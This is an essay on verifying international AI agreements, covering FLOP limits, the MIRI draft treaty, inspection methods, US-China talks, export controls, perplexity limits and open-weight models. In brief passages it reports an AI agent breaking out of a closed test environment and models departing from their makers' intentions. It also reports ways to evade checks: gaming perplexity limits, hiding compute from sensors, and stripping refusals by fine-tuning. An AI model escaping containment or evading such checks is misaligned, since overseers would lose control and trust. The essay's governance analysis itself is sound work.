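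Many researchers compare AI chips with nuclear material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, reviewed how governments checked compliance with three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with certain preparations, checking AI would pose problems no worse than those they had already managed. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that they could extend quickly once they wanted to.

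The comparison works best for supply. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most AI chips and buys its most advanced printing machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. Inspectors can count chips and record their serial numbers. Large collections of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Nvidia's H100, an American chip introduced in 2022 that many proposals use as a unit of measurement, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before any cooling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Its *Summary* (2026) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres do not train AI and the few chip suppliers are easier to watch.

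In other ways chips are much harder to control than uranium. Manufacturers sell them by the million to buyers in many industries. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, but chips fail or become outdated within a few. If 5 per cent of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre failed each year, inspectors would have to keep track of about 14 broken chips a day at that site.

Diverting plutonium creates a shortfall that the accounts may reveal, but running a forbidden program leaves the number and location of chips unchanged. Inspectors would therefore have to check how the chips were used as well as where they were.

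### Vaynman and Volpe's forecast

Vaynman and Volpe forecast that attempts to control AI will fail. They expect AI to fall in their dead zone because observers cannot easily tell military AI from civilian AI, and both armies and companies use it for many purposes. But their data set contains little direct evidence about chips because it leaves out components such as microprocessors.

A chip would probably do no better than AI in general by their criteria, because the same H100 can help train a translation service or a system for choosing bombing targets. But most compute proposals set a threshold for the size of a training run, whoever owns the model, rather than trying to separate military from civilian AI. The Allies similarly set a threshold for the speed of German aircraft.

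Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, partly agree with the forecast. They expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, but think some other AI agreements could be workable. The forecast seems sound for drone software but more doubtful for a training run that occupies a whole building.

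### A draft treaty with limits in FLOP

The most detailed legal text comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and believe that AI much more capable than people at every mental task would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. Their proposed treaty would stop progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. They concede that no government is ready to sign it.

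The United States and China would lead the agreement and jointly control the technical body that runs it. The draft sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | no report or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | advance report; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
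| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model older than the treaty | banned |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict its capabilities before training it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) similarly treats limits on compute as a substitute for a rule based on safety, because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support one.

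Each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

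Commercial inference would stay lawful under the treaty. Companies could keep their data centres and run existing models in them under monitoring. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a larger site, but could still use them over the internet, as cloud customers do now. Anyone could use up to 16 H100s without supervision, and the technical body could exempt work such as medical software and self-driving cars from the training limits. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but countries outside the treaty could not buy from them, a penalty similar to the trade restrictions in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

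The draft treaty is much harder on companies that develop new models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that amount. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because each year developers have needed about a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of ability. These companies would be in much the same position as the German aircraft makers, whose customers wanted the aircraft that the Allies had forbidden.

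The draft protects inference better than it protects developers' secrets. Before a monitored training run, inspectors would examine the training code and data at the data centre or through an approved secure channel. The developer could supervise and log their access, and the inspectors could not remove storage devices. But the technical body could also demand copies of the model, including the finished one, which is the company's main product. A chemical company, by contrast, can set an inspector's instrument to show only listed compounds. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking could leak sensitive information, but accept this because they consider the alternative worse.

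### Seven hours

To see how quickly a data centre could break the draft's main limit, suppose that it has 100,000 chips. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and on average manages 40 per cent of that:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours

The same centre would reach 10²³ FLOP in 42 minutes and 10²² in about four. Newer chips are faster. Nvidia's B200, which data centres began to install in large numbers in 2025, does about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that developers can use for training. The draft counts those operations in full. The table gives the time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent use and Scher and colleagues' estimates of how easily governments could find the site.

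| Chips at the site | Finding the site | With H100s | With B200s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | easy | 7 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 10,000 | probably fairly easy | 3 days | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | uncertain | 29 days | 6 days |
| 100 | may be difficult | 9½ months | 2 months |

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within one month. If inspectors visited the largest of these H100 sites once a month, its owner would have time for about 100 forbidden runs between visits. Monthly visits would be frequent enough only at sites with fewer than about 1,000 H100s, or about 200 B200s, and governments may not know where those sites are. At the large sites, inspectors or instruments would have to be present all the time, as they are at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant when it is separating plutonium.

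Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, so the danger is less immediate than it looks from the seven-hour figure. A run a thousand times larger, at 10²⁷ FLOP, would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months, or the same number of B200s about two months. Inspectors who caught the breach early would have time to raise the alarm before the larger run finished.

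That margin would shrink as methods improved, as it did with the limits on German airliners, but much faster. If the threefold yearly gain continued for six years, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would produce a model that takes about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The draft therefore lets the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

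Accounting for chip time would run into the same statistical problem as accounting for plutonium. Over a year, the data centre in the example would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If inspectors could measure that total to within 1 per cent, the error would equal about 12 forbidden runs, comparable to the error of ten significant quantities of plutonium at a large reprocessing plant. Daily accounts would expose a seven-hour run, but inspectors would struggle to detect one spread over the whole year, because it would need less than a thousandth of the centre's capacity.

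### Telling training from inference

A treaty that bans large training runs but permits inference requires inspectors to tell the two apart on identical hardware. The traditional way of training a large model makes this fairly easy. In pre-training, the first stage, many servers process a huge body of text together and constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. During inference, servers mostly exchange short pieces of text with users. Slow connections between groups of servers would therefore hinder pre-training but leave a chatbot service largely unaffected.

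Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes for verifying inference would probably be ineffective, because reinforcement learning needs little communication between servers.

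This also affects how a treaty counts training compute. If nine-tenths of the arithmetic in a 10²⁴ FLOP run goes into producing attempts, a rule that counted only the arithmetic used to change the weights would record 10²³ FLOP. A rule that also counted the attempts would require inspectors to know what each piece of inference was for, since the same answer to a programming question might go to a paying customer or into a training set.

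*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that broad totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of chips doing inference, would not expose a government that was determined to cheat. Inspectors would need to check individual pieces of work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for doing so:

- Devices on the network cables, called taps, record the data that passes between machines.
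- The operator commits to its records before it knows which ones inspectors will check.
- Inspectors pick records at random, and computers with no outside connection repeat the work to see whether they get the declared result.

The operator would have to load its model onto the checking computers, but those computers could not send it anywhere. Service to customers would continue as before, because most of the work would never be checked.

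Inspectors may need to repeat only a small sample of records. In the example, a seven-hour run would take up about 1 per cent of a month's chip time. If its records made up the same share of all records and would fail the check, inspectors would need to repeat about 310 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the operator spread the run over a year, inspectors would need to repeat about 3,800. Both figures assume that the taps miss nothing and that repeating honest work always gives the same answer. Neither is certain, and tiny differences in how chips round numbers can change a model's output.

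For now, inspectors could probably recognise a conventional pre-training run that a company was passing off as inference, but they could not reliably recognise reinforcement learning from network traffic alone.

### Checks that exist and checks on the drawing board

Governments could start with existing verification methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country (such as satellite images), those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules about the chips themselves. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that reports from developers cannot replace outside oversight.

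For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and worked out how several verification methods could support one another. Inspectors would have to confirm that a company's declared work was what it claimed, and that nobody did undeclared work in a known or hidden data centre. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification.

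| Layer | What it would do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | log what the chip ran | some versions are common; resisting a hostile state needs new designs |
| Network taps | compare traffic between chips with declared work | suitable devices and analysis still need development; some could fit existing chips |
| Sensors, such as power meters | check that declared work adds up to total use | unsolved technical problems; could fit existing chips |
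| Whistleblower programmes | let staff report violations | ready to use; results depend on staff loyalty |
| Interviews | expose inconsistent accounts | ready to use; results depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | find hidden sites and projects | in use; others cannot easily check the findings |

Any one layer of verification could establish compliance alone if it worked fully, but Baker and colleagues judge that a cheat could probably evade the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. With the sensors, for example, an inspector can only notice hidden work by knowing how hard the chips should be working on the declared task, and there is no agreed method for estimating that. An operator who reports 40 per cent use when the true figure is 45 could hide a good deal of work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that strong security features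 in the chips themselves would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready within months. In the meantime, they would rely on inspectors with continuous access.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting of verification researchers, a company could probably use current methods to prove which version of a model it is running, and the proof would have commercial value. Inspectors could use it to confirm that a data centre serves only permitted models, but it would not reveal what the company did with its remaining chips.

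The system that Baker and colleagues describe would not by itself restrict commercial inference. It covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Governments might, for example, agree that companies must test whether large new models could help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing them widely. A company whose model passed could sell as much inference as it liked. Small computing clusters guarded by both sides would analyse the evidence confidentially to protect models, data and code.

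Harack and colleagues propose a related scheme with two main parts. Data centres would install hardware built only for verification, and the parties would set up a separate data centre, which both had checked, to run calculations on secret data and release only the results. Harack wrote in Lawfare, an American law and security publication, in April 2026 that one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can be certain that the right program ran on the right data without seeing it. As with the system of Baker and colleagues, whether inference stays lawful would depend on the rules that the program checked. If the program tested only the size of training runs, it would not cover a company's inference for customers.

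The newest proposal is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of Chinese and Western scholars and published on 24 November. It turns governments' goals into specific claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Among the earlier proposals, inspectors and whistleblowers seem closest to oversight, Harack's calculations on secret data to proof, and network taps to infrastructure.

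This method allows commercial inference as long as the company can support its claims about that inference. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples, such as a claim that the model on a particular set of chips has passed certain tests. Inspectors would need only a yes or no answer, and the company could withhold its weights and its customers' data. Shih and colleagues add that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing. The paper's main contribution may be that Chinese and Western scholars wrote it together, since inspectors would need equipment that both governments had examined.

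### What better monitoring gives away

Better equipment may not make an agreement easier to reach. In August 2026 Daley considered a deal under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. The deal would require less of both sides than the MIRI draft, because they would gain warning of each other's progress without accepting a cap.

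A data centre may serve paying customers, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency at the same time, so regular reports of chip use could show a rival how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computers are, and how quickly the country could gather them for an emergency. The rival could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use, and could store them to analyse years later with better AI.

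Daley expects a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. The other side's domestic opponents of the agreement cite that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections was an earlier case of the same argument.

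Daley's remedy is monitoring that separates the finding on compliance from all other information and lets the inspected party confirm what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a whole system could do this against a hostile state.

The objection is strongest against detailed records. A sealed device that reported once a day whether a data centre had kept to the rules would tell a rival very little about experiments or outages, but its reports would have to be accurate. If it reported a violation, the accused government would want to know why, and the other side would want to send in inspectors. Inspections would put secrets at risk in the cases that mattered most, so the parties would need rules for managed access as well as reliable devices.

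Daley recommends that both countries test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for monitoring nuclear tests over two decades, through the Group of Scientific Experts. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, though not yet about limits on compute. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold a dialogue during President Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing the Chinese commerce ministry, reports that the first session took place in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade talks. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting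 AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should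 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

These are promises to talk, to warn and to keep people in charge. None of the announcements mentions a limit on training, a register of chips or an inspection. An incident channel could still be useful later, because governments that exchange reports have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and declarations would need the same kind of shared definitions.

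Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place in AI, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. The Soviet Union had the same reason to reject a missile freeze in 1964, and agreed to limits only after it had caught up.

### Export controls as a supplier group

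The United States already restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, including China. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on computer sales to the Soviet bloc through a supplier group called CoCom. Like the controls on missile technology, the chip rules are meant to slow other countries down and do not require the exporter to limit itself.

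The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) by IAPS, a Washington think tank. The government has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 financial year. This is more than twice what the IAEA spends on nuclear verification, but BIS has to police all American dual-use exports. IAPS thinks the most practical checks would enlist private companies and use existing technology. Exporters could carry out some of these checks voluntarily or as a condition of their licences.

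In November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration could be the start of a wider supplier group. Its signatories agreed to protect the supply chain for AI, including software, materials, know-how, ports and energy systems. ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists five working groups but says the declaration has no common control list and no binding rules on exports to China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) also reports that it imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

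The declaration has no control list, the feature that made the Zangger Committee and the Australia Group useful to customs officers. Two of the most important suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands, were also missing from the first ten signatures, though the Netherlands, where ASML is based, was expected to sign later that week. Some European Union members worried that the American proposals were too broad and might restrict their freedom to set their own technology rules.

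China sees the declaration as a bloc against it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it an "exclusive small circle". Iran made a similar complaint about the Australia Group. The nuclear suppliers were in a stronger position because they included the Soviet Union. China is the main target of the chip controls, but any limit on AI would need its consent.

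According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade officials now run much of the dialogue on AI, and the talks will probably lean towards export controls and the governance of models. That gives the two governments something to exchange. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it could replace bans on whole countries with checks on particular uses, and American companies could sell more.

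The nuclear trigger list worked in a similar way, since the sale of a listed item required IAEA safeguards. A Chinese cloud company might accept a sealed monitor on its servers to get chips it could not otherwise buy. It would have less reason to do so if Chinese manufacturers made chips nearly as good, just as the United States lost influence over India's space programme once India could build its own engines.

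## AI models

Limits on compute restrict how companies make new models, but governments may also want rules for finished ones. A trained model is a file of weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights of about one byte each, so the file is roughly 700 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send it abroad in less than ten minutes.

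Inspectors cannot account for AI models the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium. If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, the stock falls by 8 kg and inspectors have some chance of noticing, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the inventory. Inspectors could check that a company is running the model it declared by calculating a digital fingerprint, a short number derived from the whole file. Fingerprints would not help them search for stolen copies, because changing a single weight alters the fingerprint completely but hardly affects the model's answers.

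How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how it supplies the model. Most leading American companies sell their best models as an online service, in which customers send text and the company's computers return answers. The company can refuse requests, keep records, close accounts and withdraw the model within minutes. Under Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the supplier would similarly have kept the bomb and sold the customer only the excavation.

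Other developers release open-weight models, meaning that they publish the weights. Customers can run these models on their own machines and keep their data private, which is valuable to a hospital or a bank. The developer cannot see how customers use the model and cannot take it back.

### Banned uses and listed dangers

A rule based on purpose would keep AI models legal but ban certain uses of them, as the general purpose criterion does for chemicals. The European Union's AI Act already bans some uses, such as building face-recognition databases from pictures gathered indiscriminately online. But it exempts military systems, which an arms control agreement would have to cover.

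A rule that restricts AI models by purpose interferes very little with commerce but is hard to check. In the chemical industry, inspectors can sometimes tell from the quantity of a chemical that its stated purpose is false, but there is no comparable clue for models. The same copy of a model can tutor chemistry students and advise a poisoner, who may need only a few answers.

A list would name dangerous abilities and require tests for them. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks: offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction. A tester might compare how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model's help.

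A customs officer can recognise a listed pump by sight, but a tester has to elicit a model's abilities, so a low score may only mean that the tester prompted it poorly. Further training can also give the model an ability it lacked during the test. And a list covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, which is why the frog toxin that killed Navalny was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

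### A limit on predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed performance limits for AI models. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, made the case for them on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on common limits and promise not to cross one until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

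perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between five equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, which they measure after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies limit how far AI may surpass people, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they named no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty. OpenAI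 also has a commercial reason to want shared rules. In September it paused training and testing of its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of a closed test environment, and Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

A limit in FLOP loosens by itself as pre-training methods improve. A perplexity limit would not, because perplexity falls when pre-training improves, whether through more chips or a better method. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), perplexity has also stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete.

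Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, the first being that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

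OpenAI's record supports Kaplan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed most of OpenAI's other progress until late 2025. Perplexity has since fallen sharply, so a limit would restrict more today.

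Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could raise a model's measured perplexity while barely reducing its capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but a milder version is harder to detect. Suppose a developer trains a model with perplexity 5 to give one token in a hundred a probability 22,000 times too low. The loss rises by 0.1 and the perplexity to about 5.5, but the model is otherwise as good as before.

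Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexity figures are not directly comparable. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first might report a perplexity of 7.4 and the second 5.0. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could solve much of this problem with a shared set of test texts. Catching deliberate tricks is harder, because auditors would have to examine the company's training methods and data, which are among its most valuable secrets.

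The third objection is that companies would respond to the limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects this, and he considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that depart from their makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. The German aircraft makers also turned their ingenuity to what the rules still allowed.

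Companies could also keep improving their pre-training methods without using them. If methods improve threefold a year, two years under the limit would produce a ninefold gain, and a company that broke the rule could use all of it in its next training run. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. It would shorten the breakout time, leaving other governments less time to respond. They propose also limiting research into pre-training methods.

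The effect of a perplexity limit on the speed of progress is uncertain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity gained capability 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, since companies under a limit would work harder on other ways to improve their models.

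Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit with an independent judge as a first standard that companies could improve, which seems reasonable for a voluntary promise. It would be a poor sole basis for a treaty between rivals, who would have good reason to look for a version of the missing Z. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Governments could combine these measures the way the Allies did in 1922, when they classed an aircraft as military if it exceeded any one of several limits, but they would have to agree on how to measure each one.

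### Checking a model without taking it

Inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable method can yet detect in advance the harm an AI system might do. Inspectors would have to run the model and study how people use it, while the company tried to limit what else they learned.

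Government testing before release requires the least access to a model. Testers can query it remotely, as customers do, but with its usual refusals switched off, and they never need to hold the weights. However, they learn how good an unreleased product is. The company might also submit a weaker version than the one it sells, so someone has to compare the cryptographic hashes of the two files.

Tests before release miss the models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's perplexity figures, for example, include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. Evaluators working inside the company could examine such models and follow training runs in progress. But they could also learn the company's methods, which may be short enough to remember. OPCW staff promise secrecy for five years after they leave, but AI methods become outdated so fast that most of the damage from a leak would come in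 the first few months.

The inspectors' nationality matters too. *AI needs trust*, a commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute, warns that a country with its own leading AI companies might go easy on them or use inspections to spy on their rivals. It proposes that Australia contribute to an international inspectorate because Australia has no such companies, but concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral.

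Logs of AI model use contain secrets that belong largely to customers. A chemical company's invoices show who bought thiodiglycol, but a log may contain a customer's legal advice or source code. Reading a random sample of conversations would intrude on many people and find very little. In a hypothetical case where 100 of 100 million conversations break the rules, an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding one.

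Software could search all the conversations and pass on only suspicious ones. If it caught 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in a thousand, it would produce about 1,100 false alarms for each real case it caught. People would have to read the flagged conversations, or the software would need further clues, such as repeated attempts from one account.

Some checks require the weights themselves, such as testing whether a little extra training brings out a hidden ability. As a form of managed access, the company could load the weights onto a computer in a guarded room with no outside connection, where inspectors would run agreed tests and take away only the results. This would protect the weights well. If inspectors could take out one megabyte of results a day, about as much text as a long book, smuggling out a 700-gigabyte model would take some 1,900 years.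 But a description of how the company trained the model would fit into the first day's allowance, so the company would have to keep that information out of the room.

### The American controls of 2026

In 2026, the United States began testing AI models before release without publishing the rules. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. Even voluntary testing burdens companies, though. If a model is its company's best for six months, a 30-day wait equals a sixth of that time. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing the usual rulemaking process.

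Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Egan (2026), a former government lawyer, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

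The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reported that Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

The rule was aimed at foreigners, but it became a complete ban for commercial users. American firms that had built products on the two models lost access to them for 19 days, and customers everywhere learned that Washington could remove an American model overnight. The restriction was hard to justify for long because competitors still offered models of comparable ability. The nuclear suppliers had the same difficulty, since refusing a customer achieved little if the customer could go elsewhere. Anthropic could avoid a full withdrawal next time by checking customers' nationality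 in advance, but that would add cost and drive some customers away.

Export controls on equipment usually stop a shipment before the customer has it. The June order interrupted a service that people were already using, and it worked so quickly only because Anthropic alone held the weights. It also came without published criteria, whereas a chemical company knows which tonnages bring inspectors and how they will grade a discrepancy. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) presented the episode as further evidence that AI needs more stable regulation.

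The companies and the White House then agreed on a looser, voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six firms signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the audits would be independent and that President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves".

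The testing framework was still unpublished in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice and asks which models it covers and who may see it. Such secrecy protects the companies, but outsiders cannot judge whether the tests would catch anything.

Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters for any treaty, since China would not accept American assurances about American models. International inspectors could build on national testing, as the IAEA does when it checks the accounts that national offices keep. They would need access to the test records and the right to repeat some tests.

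### Open-weight models

These controls work poorly once a developer has published a model's weights. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9 per cent of them obey a government order to delete it, ten copies remain, and the owner of any one of them can make more. Users can also remove the model's refusals with a little extra training, and they leave no log that an inspector could read. Running a large model takes several expensive chips, but the MIRI draft would leave sixteen H100s unsupervised, and those have enough memory for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

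A perplexity limit is particularly weak for open-weight models. Because o3 gained its lead over GPT-4o almost entirely after pre-training, an open-weight model could comply with the limit and become far more capable when someone else trained it further, without its developer having broken any rule. Testers would therefore have to judge how capable a skilled user could make the model, and that user might have better training methods a year later.

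Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right points, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The most obvious point is before publication, when governments could require tests, or ask developers to offer a model as a service for several months and publish the weights only if no serious misuse appeared. After publication, governments could still restrict particular users' access to chips and cloud computing, which would hinder large operations more than small ones.

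American law may limit restrictions on publishing model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Foreign developers are a larger obstacle. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish strong models, so an American restriction would mostly move users to Chinese models unless China adopted the same rule.

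A ban on publishing the most capable models would also end a lawful business. Firms that need to keep their data private would have to trust a service provider, and researchers could no longer study the weights. Delaying publication would harm these groups much less. An agreement could do the most about publication because nobody can reverse it.

### Regulating behaviour

Vaynman and Volpe, who expect limits on AI capability to fail, advise governments to regulate behaviour instead. The American promise not to test destructive anti-satellite missiles does this, since it leaves every country free to own the missiles and restricts only what it does with them. Governments could similarly agree not to let an AI model launch nuclear weapons, or not to use one to attack hospitals' computers. Companies could go on selling models, and no inspector would need to see the weights. The understanding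 Bessent reported after the Shenzhen meeting, that people should always take part in military decisions, is also about behaviour.

The main objection to rules that ban certain uses of a technology is that other governments see a violation only after the harm. The ban on using chlorine as a weapon did not protect the people of Kafr Zeita from an attack, and the OPCW's investigators named the force responsible more than nine years later. Such rules deter a government that expects exposure and cares about the consequences. They do not lengthen breakout time, and they offer little reassurance if the first violation could be catastrophic. Providing AI models as online services reduces the problem somewhat, because the provider can refuse a forbidden request before any harm occurs, but a government that runs its own copy of a model avoids that check.

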